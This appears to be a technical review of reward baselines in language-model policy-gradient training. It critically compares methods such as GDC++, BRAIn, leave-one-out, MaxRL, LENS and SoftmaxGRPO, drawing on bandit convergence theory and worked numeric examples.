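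Korbak and colleagues state that GDC++ ended closer to the target in all ten tasks, but their figures show one exception. In a task that combined sports vocabulary with a gender balance, the divergence from the target was 0.24 for GDC and 0.87 for GDC++. These estimates may not be reliable, because the untrained model's divergence on the other combined task is listed as 0.00, which is impossible for a model that rarely satisfies the constraint.

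### Four batch sizes

Korbak and colleagues then repeated two tasks with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. One was to generate texts containing the word "amazing", and the other was to generate texts in which each of four topics appears a quarter of the time. GDC++ did better than GDC at every batch size, with the largest advantage in small batches. On the "amazing" task, GDC++ needed 1 million samples with batches of 256, and 4 million with batches of 2,048, before half of its texts contained the word. GDC with batches of 256 never reached half.

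The smaller batches used a quarter of the samples but about twice as many updates, roughly 3,900 against 1,950. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so one might also reuse each large batch for several updates. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds the caveat that 1 million samples reused this way might have worked about as well. The thesis therefore says only that small batches "might" make training more sample-efficient, whereas the original paper had presented this as a result.

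The claim that GDC "never" reached one half also needs a qualification. The listed settings give 4,500 updates per run. If that applied here, the GDC run ended at 1.15 million samples, only about 600 updates after GDC++ reached one half. GDC might have reached it with more training. The paper reports no error bars for this comparison, although Korbak and colleagues say differences between random seeds were negligible.

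### Less noise, or fewer bad outputs pushed up?

Korbak and colleagues attribute the baseline's benefit to lower variance. They measured variance on two tasks with three random seeds each, and both the gradients and the weights varied less with the baseline.

By a rough calculation, the baseline should help more as the policy satisfies the constraint more often. Suppose a share s of the policy's texts satisfies the constraint, and that the policy otherwise has the right relative probabilities. On fresh samples and after division by Z, a satisfying text has a weight of 1/s and a violating text has a weight of 0. The baseline lowers the mean squared weight from 1/s to 1/s − 1, which removes a fraction s of the noise if we ignore differences in the length of the score vectors. The reduction is almost nothing at the start, when s is small. At s = 0.5, the weights change from 2 and 0 to +1 and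 −1, and the noise halves. At s = 0.9, the noise falls by 90 percent.

Halving the variance has the same effect as doubling the batch size, so by this estimate GDC with 512 samples should be about as noisy near s = 0.5 as GDC++ with 256. GDC with 512 samples did pass 0.5, reaching 0.65. Variance alone could therefore explain the result on "amazing".

The experiment is less informative about whether bad outputs gain probability. If P(y) = π₀(y) · b(y), a violating text has a weight of zero, so GDC never raises its probability directly. The probability can still rise if the text resembles a satisfying text in the same batch, because the two share parameters. GDC++ counteracts this by giving sampled violations a negative weight. But Korbak and colleagues didn't track the probabilities of individual violating texts, so their results can't show whether any of them became more likely.

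With constraints on proportions, positive weights raise the probability of texts that the model already produces too often. Suppose 20 percent of a model's texts mention a woman and the target is 50 percent. The normalised weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for texts that mention a woman and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for texts that don't. Subtracting the baseline of 1 gives +1.5 and −0.375. Without the baseline, a batch that happened to contain only texts that don't mention a woman would make such texts more common, as in the three-output model.

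With 256 samples, an update is very unlikely to go the wrong way. If we treat the two kinds of text as two outputs with their own logits, that happens only if at most 15 of the 256 texts mention a woman, and the expected number is 51. A batch of 256 is therefore large enough to tell two common kinds of text apart, even though it's small for estimating a language model's gradient. For individual texts, which are far rarer, the sampling noise at this batch size is still much larger than the implicit penalty on a bad text.

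A baseline slightly below the smallest weight could separate the two explanations. In the example, subtracting 0.6 leaves weights of 1.9 and 0.025. This removes much of what the weights share without making any negative. If training improved as much as with the full baseline, negative weights would not be necessary for the improvement. Korbak and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### Noise that the baseline leaves in place

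The baseline helps little when the required word is rare. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak et al., 2023) reports that GPT-2 writes "amazing" in about one text in a thousand. At that rate, a batch of 256 texts from the starting model has a 77 percent chance of containing none with the word. When one does appear, its normalised weight is about 1,000, so subtracting the baseline of 1 makes little difference.

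Go and colleagues kept the baseline and changed the divergence that training minimises. On word constraints, forward KL did worse than every alternative they tried, even when success was measured by forward KL itself. Larger batches reduced its variance, but it still did worse. The most consistent alternative was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which the weight before any baseline is log(1 + p(y)/π(y)) − log 2. A ratio of 1,000 gives a weight of 6.2, and a violating text gets −0.69. Because this weight both limits outliers and pushes violations down, its success doesn't show which effect matters more.

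They also tested the baseline separately, again on "amazing", and it helped. The benefit was greatest for reverse KL, whose weights can be negative even without a baseline. This is some evidence that a baseline does more than supply negative weights.

### BRAIn: weights and baseline from the same group

Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) applied distribution matching to summaries and chat replies in *BRAIN*, where each prompt has its own target and Z. The target is the reward-tilted distribution, and a parameter γ sets how strongly the reward counts. They object to positive-only weights because these raise the probability of every sampled reply, whatever its reward. They hypothesise that low-reward replies need negative weights when the samples come from a distribution far from the target.

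Their method, BRAIn, estimates both parts of the weight by self-normalised importance sampling, which divides each ratio by the sum of the ratios in the group. For n replies from a sampling distribution μ, it computes

α_i = exp(R_i/γ) · π₀(y_i)/μ(y_i) and β_i = π(y_i)/μ(y_i),

and gives reply i the weight α_i/Σα_j − β_i/Σβ_j. The first fraction estimates how much of the group's probability the reply should have under the target, and the second how much it has under the current policy.

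If four fresh replies from the starting model have rewards 2, 0, 0 and 0, and γ = 1, the first fractions are 0.71 for the best reply and 0.10 for each of the others. All β_i are 1, so the second fraction is 0.25 for every reply, which is the group mean of the first fractions. The weights are therefore +0.46 for the best reply and −0.15 for each of the others. The downward push on a bad reply ends if training reduces its second fraction to 0.10, matching its first, and its weight becomes positive if the second fraction falls further.

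GDC++ weights also average to zero, but only over many batches. BRAIn's weights sum to zero within every group, and BRAIn doesn't need an estimate of Z.

Pandey and colleagues tested each part by removing it. They measured how often the reward model used in training preferred the new reply to a reference reply:

| Task | BRAIn | Baseline without self-normalisation | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
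| Summaries of Reddit posts | 95.2% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| Helpful and harmless chat | 95.4% | 59.1% | 58.3% |

A baseline without self-normalisation also gives some replies negative weights, but it was barely better than no baseline, so negative weights were evidently not enough here. One likely reason is that such a baseline doesn't cancel within a group of 32, so the replies to a prompt still receive a shared push up or down. The samples were also old, because training made 250 updates between refreshes of the sampling distribution and kept using replies from earlier rounds. This makes the ratios β_i vary more.

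The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variance either, because self-normalisation changes the average update. Pandey and colleagues prove that BRAIn follows the gradient of a different objective, the expected KL divergence between the two sets of fractions. The target distribution is still this objective's only minimum.

In a toy problem where the target is a normal distribution with mean 0, the policy is one with mean 1, and both have variance 1, BRAIn's measured gradient variance was much lower than that of GDC or GDC++. We can calculate the variance exactly for GDC and GDC++ when the samples come from the policy. With one sample, the gradient with respect to the policy's mean has variance 12.6 for GDC and 9.6 for GDC++, so subtracting the baseline Z removes only about a quarter of the variance.

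In the chat task, BRAIn improved as the group grew from two to eight replies and then levelled off. Groups of this size are much smaller than the smallest batch in the GDC++ experiment.

### Does Z have to be accurate?

GDC++ relies on an estimate of Z, which is harder to get when every prompt has its own Z. Later results suggest that the estimate may not need to be very precise. *GFlowRL* (2026) examines FlowRL, a related method in which a learned estimate of log Z enters the policy's weight as an additive constant, much like a baseline. Replacing the estimate with random numbers of similar size left the average score about the same (36.19 with random numbers and 35.63 with the learned estimate).

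*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applies the GDC target to mathematical proofs that a program can check. The method still needs Z to compute p(y)/π(y), but not for the baseline. Each proof gets a weight of (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, up to a maximum, from which the method subtracts the average weight of the other proofs sampled for the same theorem. With α = 0, the weight before the cap and baseline are applied is the forward KL weight of GDC++. With α = 0.5, a ratio of 1,000 gives a weight of about 31 instead of 999. Low values of α gave the best chance of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts, and high values gave the best accuracy with a single attempt.

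## Bandit problems in which the baseline decides where training ends

The experiments with GDC++ could not show whether its baseline helped by lowering the variance or by making bad outputs less likely. Bandit problems allow a cleaner test because they are small enough for us to find two baselines that give the gradient estimate exactly the same variance, then check whether training ends at the same policy with both. A bandit is a choice among a few actions, or arms, each with its own reward and with no prompt or other context. The three-output model was a bandit, and the policy here is again a softmax over one logit per arm.

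General optimisation theory typically guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) points out that this guarantee is weak, since the gradient is zero for any policy that always picks the same arm, whether or not that arm is the best.

### Equal variance, different endpoints

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Variance Reduction*, used three arms that always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. Each update used a single draw, the smallest possible batch. They trained with the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. With one logit per arm, only the logit of the drawn arm a changes:

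Δz_a = η (r_a − b) / p_a.

Dividing by p_a compensates for how rarely the policy draws the arm, so the average change in each logit is η(r_a − b) whatever the current policy. The best arm's logit therefore gains an average of 0.3η on the second-best arm's per update, whatever the baseline.

The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline b with its minimum at b*, so b* + ½ and b* − ½ give equal variance. Chung and colleagues compared these two baselines with b* itself, which changes as the policy changes, and ran each 40 times. Their starting policy gave the best arm a probability of 0.6 percent, the second-best 12 percent and the worst 88 percent. Many runs with b* − ½ and some with b* ended at the wrong arm, while training with b* + ½ reliably found the best arm.

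From a uniform start, the minimum-variance baseline b* did well, but b* − ½ still failed in some runs. All runs with b* + ½ identified the best arm, although their rewards fluctuated more. Variance can't explain why b* − ½ and b* + ½ performed differently, since they have the same variance, or why b* did worse than b* + ½ from the unfavourable start.

### How a policy commits to the wrong arm

At the uniform policy b* is 0.57, so the lower baseline is 0.07. If the policy draws the arm with reward 0.7, that draw gets a weight of +0.63, which makes the arm more likely to be drawn again, as in Williams's two-output example. Chung and colleagues call this loop committal behaviour. The higher baseline is 1.07, which makes all three weights negative. Each draw lowers the probability of the arm drawn, so the policy keeps sampling the others.

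The loop can last forever if the chance of drawing another arm shrinks fast enough. Suppose this chance is 1/2 at the first draw, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. The probability of never drawing another arm is then (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, which is about 0.29. If the chance shrinks more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is zero and the policy is certain to draw another arm eventually.

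With the natural gradient, if the drawn arm's weight stays above some positive constant, each draw raises its logit by at least a fixed amount. The chance of drawing any other arm then shrinks exponentially, as in the first case. Whether the policy can get stuck on a wrong arm therefore depends on that arm's weight once it dominates. The table shows this weight when the policy gives 99 percent probability to the arm with reward 0.7 and divides the rest equally between the other two.

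| Baseline | Its value | Weight of the 0.7 arm | Can the policy stay there forever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.70 | Yes |
| b* − ½ | 0.00 | +0.70 | Yes |
| b* | 0.50 | +0.20 | Yes |
| Policy's mean reward | 0.698 | +0.002 | No |
| Fixed value between the two best rewards | 0.85 | −0.15 | No |
| b* + ½ | 1.00 | −0.30 | No |

The minimum-variance baseline, b*, does badly here because it gives more weight to the rewards of arms with long score vectors, and an arm that the policy almost always draws has a very short one. As the probability of drawing the 0.7 arm approaches 1, b* approaches 0.5, the average of the other two rewards, so the 0.7 arm's reward stays about 0.2 above the baseline. Chung and colleagues prove that, even from a uniform start, a policy trained with b* can end up drawing this arm forever.

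Any fixed baseline between the two best rewards provably leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance. Only the best arm has a positive weight under such a baseline, so every draw raises that arm's probability. But choosing the baseline requires knowing roughly what the two best rewards are, which a learner doesn't know in advance.

Chung and colleagues tested a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. This baseline gives even the arm with zero reward a weight of +1. At the three step sizes they tried, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs ended at the wrong arm.

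These failures can occur even when the average update always favours the best arm. If the best arm's probability has fallen to 0.001, one draw of it moves its logit by 1,000η times the draw's weight. As the policy puts more probability on another arm, such draws become rarer and their updates larger. These updates keep the average over all possible runs moving towards the best arm, but many individual runs never include one.

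### Why the mean reward is enough

The policy's mean reward, or state-value baseline, is closer to what developers use. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) studied it in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, using the same natural gradient and one draw per update. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, training ends at a wrong arm with positive probability. With the mean reward as baseline, training reaches the best arm with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

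The proof is easiest to follow with fixed rewards. If the policy draws an arm that pays more than the mean, that arm's probability rises. If it draws one that pays less, the probability falls. Either way the mean reward goes up or stays the same, and since it can't exceed the best arm's reward, it must approach a limit. The average gain from one update is at least

(η / (1 + η)) · p* · (r* − b)²,

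where p* is the best arm's probability, r* its reward and b the mean reward. Progress can therefore stop short of the best arm only if p* shrinks towards zero.

When the baseline b is the policy's mean reward, training doesn't settle on a wrong arm. Suppose a wrong arm a is taking over, so that its probability p_a approaches 1 and the mean reward approaches r_a. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the weight r_a − b is at most 1 − p_a, so each draw of a raises its logit by less as p_a grows. The logit therefore grows only like log t over t steps, and the chance of drawing another arm shrinks no faster than 1/t. The policy must then keep drawing other arms, including better ones. Once the better arms have gained enough probability, the mean reward exceeds r_a, and each draw of a lowers its probability.

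If p* is bounded away from zero, each update reduces the remaining shortfall by an amount proportional to the square of that shortfall, which gives the 1/t rate. The bound on p* depends on the starting policy and on luck, so the constant in front of 1/t can be very large.

Mei and colleagues conclude that the baseline works by making updates less aggressive. They measure aggressiveness with the committal rate, which *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) introduced. If the policy draws the same arm at every update, the rate is the largest power α for which the chance of drawing another arm falls at least as fast as 1/t^α after t updates. A policy with a rate above 1 can stay on a wrong arm forever. The rate is infinite for the natural gradient without a baseline and 1 when the baseline is the mean reward.

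They argue against variance reduction as the explanation on the grounds that the variance grows without limit as any arm's probability approaches zero, with or without the baseline. This proves that training can succeed without bounded variance, but not that lower variance is useless. Chung and colleagues' test of two baselines with equal variance is more direct evidence that something besides variance matters.

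The theorem also suggests that a wrong arm doesn't need a negative weight from the start. While the policy mostly chooses that arm, a mean-reward baseline may still give it a positive weight, but one too small for the policy to get stuck on it. The weight becomes negative later, when better arms have raised the mean.

With noisy rewards, the theorem uses a step size proportional to the drawn arm's probability, p_a, and to the distance between the arm's true mean reward and the baseline. The factor of p_a cancels the division by p_a in the update, so this version covers a much gentler update than the one that fails without a baseline. The learner would also have to know the true mean rewards to set the step size.

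### Ordinary gradients rarely get stuck forever, but can get stuck for long

Language-model training normally uses the ordinary gradient rather than the natural gradient. With the ordinary gradient, drawing arm a changes its logit by η(r_a − b)(1 − p_a), which shrinks as the arm's probability p_a approaches 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a softmax bandit trained this way converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant step size. In that setting, the baseline affects how long training takes but not which arm the policy converges to.

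Even when all weights stay positive, a baseline can greatly shorten the time a policy takes to draw the better arm. If a policy with two arms and a single parameter, the log-odds, has so far drawn only the worse arm, with a constant positive weight w (reward minus baseline) and learning rate η, its chance of drawing the better arm at update t is about 1/(ηwt). The chance of not having drawn it after T updates falls roughly as T^(−1/(ηw)). If the rewards are 10 and 9 and η = 1, making the run ten times longer reduces the share of runs that have never drawn the better arm by only about 23 percent without a baseline, but by about 90 percent with a baseline of 8.

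Chung and colleagues saw such delays when they repeated the three-armed experiment with the ordinary gradient. When all three arms started with equal probability, every run reached the best arm by the end except some with the lower baseline. When the two worse arms each started with a probability of about 49 percent, a few runs with b* also failed to reach the best arm in time.

Even with the mean reward as the baseline, training can take a long time to correct a bad start. Mei and colleagues simulated 20 arms with very noisy rewards, in which the best arm paid 0.97 on average and the second-best 0.95. The policy initially chose the second-best arm with 88 percent probability and took about 8 million updates to move away from it. The *BroRL* model had stopped improving after 3,000 updates, so a guarantee that can take millions of updates to take effect offers little protection in language-model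 training.

The baseline's effect is less consistent in tasks where one choice leads to another, such as a language model writing token by token. Chung and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 on the way to one worth 1. With the natural gradient, low baselines made the agent settle early on poor routes, and with the lowest baseline it ended up reaching no goal. With the ordinary gradient, raising or lowering the baseline by the same amount made little difference. When they scaled these shifts to match the size of the advantages, the higher baseline kept the agent's choices more varied but reduced its reward.

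### What carries over to language models

A language model almost never draws the same long text twice, so any committal loop has to act through shared parameters, committing the model to a style or a way of solving a problem. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the convergence guarantee to bandits whose logits are linear functions of shared parameters. The guarantee holds for any constant step size, but only if the features that describe the arms meet certain conditions. The theorem does not cover language models, because their features change during training.

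Small steps make the loop slower, and larger batches make it less likely that an update misses the better outputs. Adam, the usual optimiser, may have the opposite effect, because it divides each parameter's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes and so can enlarge steps that the factor 1 − p_a has made small. These convergence theorems don't cover Adam.

Mei and colleagues leave open what happens when the baseline is an estimate, as it always is for language models. The group mean limits updates in a similar way, because a group with equal rewards produces no update. If a policy always gives the same wrong answer to a prompt, training on that prompt therefore makes the answer neither more nor less likely.

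The reward scale also matters. A model can commit to a wrong answer only if that answer gets a positive weight, which can't happen if wrong answers earn 0 and the baseline is not negative. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models with such rewards on fresh samples and compared constant baselines of 0 and 1 with the group mean. A baseline of 0 trains only on correct answers, and a baseline of 1 only on incorrect ones. Single-answer accuracy was similar for all three baselines, which fits the bandit results because none of them gives a wrong answer a positive weight. A model trained with a baseline of 0 could still commit to one correct answer and neglect the others, which single-answer accuracy wouldn't reveal.

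*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that when its training method, FRPO, ran without a baseline, the model ended up choosing tokens completely at random. The paper attributes this to high variance and cites Chung and Mei as evidence that the baseline can determine where training converges. But committal behaviour makes a policy too certain, and this model became as uncertain as possible, so committal behaviour probably wasn't the cause.

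Graded rewards come closer to the three-armed problem. *CoRPO* (2025), which adopts Mei and colleagues' view of baselines, warns that with the group mean as baseline, an incorrect answer can receive a positive advantage if it is better than the rest of its group. If four wrong solutions receive 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for partial progress, the mean is 0.2 and the best of them gets a weight of +0.3. Similarly, at Chung and colleagues' unfavourable start, the mean reward was only about 0.09, so the arm with reward 0.7 had a positive advantage even though it was not the best arm. Training with the mean reward as baseline still found the best arm from there, but so slowly that they ran it for twice as many updates as the others.

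## Group mean, leave-one-out and other averages compared

In the bandit problems, the policy's exact mean reward was a safe baseline. For a language model that mean is unknown, so developers estimate it from samples or do without it. The options differ in how much compute they need, how noisy they are with only a few outputs per prompt, and what happens when all those outputs are equally bad.

### The options and their costs

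In the table, G is the group size, N is the number of outputs in the whole batch and s is an output's score vector. The entries assume fresh samples and rewards that don't depend on the other outputs.

| Baseline for output i | Formula | Extra cost | Effect on the average update | If all G outputs earn the same reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | c | None | None | Every weight is R − c |
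| Running average | Mean of the prompt's earlier rewards | Repeated visits to each prompt | None | Every weight is R minus the past average |
| Batch average | Mean reward of all N outputs | None | Factor (N − 1)/N | Every weight is R minus the batch average |
| Group mean | Σ R_j / G | At least two outputs per prompt | Factor (G − 1)/G | No update |
| Leave-one-out | Σ_{j≠i} R_j / (G − 1) | At least two outputs per prompt | None | No update |
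| Learned value function | V(prompt and text so far) | A second network | None | Every weight is R − V |
| Variance-minimising | Σ_{j≠i} ‖s_j‖² R_j / Σ_{j≠i} ‖s_j‖² | A gradient norm for every output | None | No update |

A constant baseline works if the developer knows the scale of the rewards. A batch average adapts to the scale but doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. Suppose a model solves half the prompts in a batch 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The batch average is about 0.5, so on every prompt correct answers get a weight of about +0.5 and wrong ones about −0.5, and the mean squared weight is about 0.25. Subtracting each prompt's own success rate instead would lower it to 0.09. The difference arises because the batch average raises the weight of every answer to an easy prompt by about 0.4 and lowers the weight of every answer to a hard prompt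 by the same amount.

A running average for each prompt avoids this and needs only one output each time the prompt comes up. However, the average lags behind the policy, and if the training set is large, each prompt may come up only a few times.

A learned value function can apply what it learned from one prompt to another and update its estimate as the text is generated. Han and Hu point out that this requires predicting the reward from unfinished text, which is often difficult. A poor prediction adds noise and can give individual outputs a weight of the wrong sign.

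The variance-minimising baseline requires the norm of each output's score vector, but ordinary training computes only the summed gradient of a batch. The number of tokens can serve as a proxy for the squared norm. If the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, ‖s‖² grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the baseline becomes a length-weighted mean reward. For example, with three correct answers of 500 tokens (reward 1) and a wrong one of 2,000 (reward 0), the plain mean is 0.75 and the length-weighted mean is 0.43. Using the length-weighted mean changes the weights from +0.25 and −0.75 to +0.57 and −0.43, which reduces the influence of the long wrong answer, the largest source of noise. Less noise doesn't guarantee better training, since in the bandit problems this baseline could leave the policy on a wrong arm forever.

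### Group mean and leave-one-out

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a method from 2019, compares each output with the average of the others in its group. If one of four answers is correct, the correct answer gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, instead of the +0.75 and −0.25 under the group mean. Every leave-one-out weight is 4/3 of the corresponding group-mean weight, and in general

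R_i − (leave-one-out baseline) = G/(G − 1) · (R_i − group mean).

The group-mean update is therefore the leave-one-out update times (G − 1)/G, which is 1/2 for groups of two and 63/64 for groups of 64. Han and Hu call the two methods practically equivalent, since the learning rate can absorb a constant factor. The factor could still matter if groups in one batch have different sizes, because the group mean then gives less weight to prompts with fewer outputs. It also weakens the reward relative to a fixed KL penalty.

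Both baselines are noisy in small groups. With G outputs per prompt, leave-one-out estimates the mean from the other G − 1, which multiplies the mean squared weight by G/(G − 1). In the example with easy and hard prompts, this weight is 0.12 with four outputs per prompt and 0.18 with two, both below the 0.25 under the batch average.

A leave-one-out baseline can raise or lower the variance of the update, depending on the prompt. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the model succeeds with probability p, and an output's score vector is unrelated to its reward. For groups of G outputs, the variance is then proportional to p/G without a baseline and to p(1 − p)/(G − 1) with leave-one-out. The baseline lowers the variance only if a group contains more than one correct answer on average (pG > 1). With groups of four, it raises the variance by about 20 percent on a prompt that the model solves 10 percent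 of the time, and lowers it by a factor of 7.5 on one that the model solves 90 percent of the time.

### When subtracting the group mean changes the objective

The factor (G − 1)/G is a special case of a more general rule. Let the update be the average of w_i s_i over a group, with weights w_i that may depend on all the sampled outputs, and let w̄ be their mean. The average of w̄ times the sum of the scores is the gradient of E[w̄], so subtracting the group mean removes

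(1/G) ∇E[w̄]

from the average update. For independent rewards, E[w̄] is the expected reward J, and subtracting the mean removes 1/G of the gradient that training follows anyway. For other weights it can remove something else. If a length-weighted mean includes the output's own reward, for instance, the removed part is the gradient of a different average, and a change of learning rate can't restore it.

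Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked out a case in which the rewards themselves depend on the group. They trained a model to draw at random from a distribution stated in the prompt. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678. No single draw is right or wrong in this task, so they reward an outcome that the model produces too rarely and penalise one that it produces too often:

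R_i = 2 · (q(x_i) − share of the other G − 1 outputs with outcome x_i),

where x_i is the outcome of output i and q(x_i) its target probability. Without a further baseline, the average update reduces the squared distance Σ (π(x) − q(x))² at any group size. Subtracting the group mean gives

−((G − 1)/G) ∇Σ (π(x) − q(x))² + (1/G) ∇Σ π(x)².

The last sum is the collision probability κ from the three-output model, and raising it concentrates the policy on fewer outcomes. The bias arises because output i counts towards the frequencies used in the other outputs' rewards, and the group mean includes those rewards.

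The effect is large in small groups. With two outputs, the frequencies cancel and the weights become q(x₁) − q(x₂) and its negative, so always giving the most probable outcome minimizes the objective. For a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads, that means heads every time. By the paper's formula, the minimum is at 80 percent heads with groups of four and 70.3 percent with groups of 64. For groups of G outputs, where G is at least three, the total variation distance between the minimum and the target (the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes) is at most 1/(G − 2).

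A leave-one-out baseline doesn't solve this problem, because its weights are G/(G − 1) times the group-mean weights for any rewards. Both baselines therefore bias training toward the same wrong distribution. A constant baseline would avoid the bias. Leaving the output out does help when computing the reward, because the concentrating term nearly doubles if each output counts itself in the frequency of its outcome.

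Arabi and colleagues kept the group mean because its bias is small at their group size of 64. Training lowered the model's probability of heads to 0.041 for a coin with a target of 0.005. Across most of the training distributions, the median excess in total variation distance over a perfect sampler fell from 0.477 to 0.101.

### Weights that depend on how many outputs succeed

Even with independent rewards, the weights can depend on the whole group. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) maximise log p instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, which makes hard prompts count more. It also equals the average score of the correct outputs. Their method, MaxRL, therefore divides the summed scores of the K correct outputs by K, whereas REINFORCE divides by G. As an average over the group, this gives each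 correct output weight G/K and each wrong one weight 0.

A finite group can't fully follow log p, since it sometimes contains no correct answer. The average update is instead

Σ_{k=1}^{G} (1/k) ∇pass@k = [(1 − (1 − p)^G)/p] ∇p.

The order of MaxRL's objective is the number of terms in it. Order 1 is ordinary reward training, and the update approaches the gradient of log p as the order grows. Larger groups raise the order, so they change what MaxRL optimises as well as reducing noise.

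The mean weight in a group is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is pass@G. By the general rule, subtracting it removes (1/G) ∇pass@G, which is the last term of the sum. This lowers the order from G to G − 1, so with groups of two, MaxRL reduces to ordinary reward training.

Tajwar and colleagues describe the step differently, as subtracting the average score of all outputs. This average has mean zero, so subtracting it in every group would leave the order at G. But in a group without a correct answer, it would push down the probability of every output, so they skip the update there. They report that skipping it is simpler and works better in practice. Skipping also lowers the order by one, because the subtracted term no longer averages to zero over the remaining groups.

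*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to graded rewards between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, treats every reward level as a pass mark and maximises the log-probability of exceeding it, averaged over all levels. At each level, the outputs that exceed it share one unit of credit equally, and an output's weight is the sum of its shares.

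For four outputs with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 2.23, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.10, on a scale where the update averages over the group. The best output gets over three times the weight of the middle two because it alone exceeds the reward levels between 0.5 and 0.9. Subtracting the mean weight of 0.90 gives +1.33, −0.27, −0.27 and −0.80. If the rewards themselves were the weights, the mean would be 0.5, and subtracting it would give the middle two outputs zero weight.

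The weights always average to the highest reward in the group, so their expected mean is the expected best reward among G outputs. TailRL's average update is a sum like MaxRL's, with the expected best of k outputs in place of pass@k. Here too, subtracting the mean removes the last term and lowers the order from G to G − 1, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove.

### Groups in which every output earns the same reward

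Most groups on a hard prompt may contain only failures. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 answers per question. Nearly 45 percent of groups had no correct answer early in training, and about 35 percent had none at the end. With a group-mean or leave-one-out baseline, all the answers in these groups get zero weight.

A constant, a batch average or a learned value used as the baseline would push down the probability of every response in a group that contains only failures. With a constant baseline b and 0/1 rewards, such groups contribute a share b(1 − p)^(G−1) of the average update, where p is the model's true success rate and G is the group size. For p = 0.05 and G = 8, this share is 35 percent with b = 0.5, but only 3.5 percent with b = p. An accurate value function would therefore push failures on hard prompts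 down only slightly, and much less than a batch average of 0.5 would.

These updates raise the success rate on average, but none contains a correct answer, and on a hard prompt the squeezing effect probably moves most of the removed probability to other wrong answers. The choice of baseline matters even more for methods that deliberately fill groups with bad outputs.

Arabi and colleagues also tried scoring all 64 draws together by how well they matched the target distribution. This gave every draw the same reward, and the gradient was zero at every step of a ten-step trial. Splitting 256 draws into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores produced a signal, but the median error on most of the training distributions was the same at the end as at the start.

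Feng and colleagues' remedy for failed groups, called LENS, distinguishes between failures by the model's confidence. They start from a model that estimates whether an answer is correct and show that fitting it by maximum likelihood penalises wrong answers more when the policy gives them higher probability. In the practical version, a wrong answer earns

−(1/G) · c/(D − c),

where c is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In a group without a correct answer, D is twice the largest c. Using the average per token keeps the penalty from depending mainly on length.

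Suppose four wrong answers have c = 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their rewards are −0.25, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.08. LENS then subtracts the group mean, which leaves −0.09, +0.01, +0.01 and +0.08, and multiplies these weights by 0.25 so that failed groups count less than others. The least confident mistake gets the largest positive weight, although it is just as wrong as the rest. LENS therefore moves probability from confident mistakes towards unlikely outputs, including other mistakes. This may help the model explore, but it doesn't lower the probability of every wrong answer.

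Feng and colleagues compared LENS with GRPO on the MATH benchmark, using 16 answers to each of 32 questions per update. Averaged over two runs, single-answer accuracy rose from 54.1 to 56.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 67.1 to 68.6 percent for Qwen-2.5-3B-Base. Pass@16 rose from 72.7 to 75.3 percent and from 82.7 to 84.4 percent. Two runs are too few to measure the variation between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The consistency of the gain is more convincing, because LENS scored higher for both models at every k they tried, and they also report improvements with a second training set. LENS also changes the rewards of wrong answers in mixed groups, but Feng and colleagues say that separate tests showed strong improvements from the failed groups alone.

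Some other proposed methods keep a running baseline, so that a group whose answers all fail gets a non-zero weight. Others draw more answers to hard prompts, so that fewer groups fail entirely.

### How strongly each prompt counts

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, build the centring into the weights. For M outputs with rewards R_i and a temperature τ, they compute

w_i = exp(R_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(R_j/τ), A_i = M w_i − 1.

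The w_i add up to 1, so the values M w_i always average 1. The baseline is therefore the constant 1, which needs no estimation and adds no bias. At the first update from the starting model, the SoftmaxGRPO weights are M times the BRAIn weights at the same temperature.

A high temperature turns A_i into the group-mean advantage divided by τ. With 0/1 rewards, a low temperature gives MaxRL of order M − 1. For a group of eight, each cell below shows the weight of a correct answer and then that of a wrong one:

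| Method | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | +0.88, −0.13 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.13, −0.88 |
| Group mean divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| MaxRL with the mean subtracted | +7.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.14, −1.00 |
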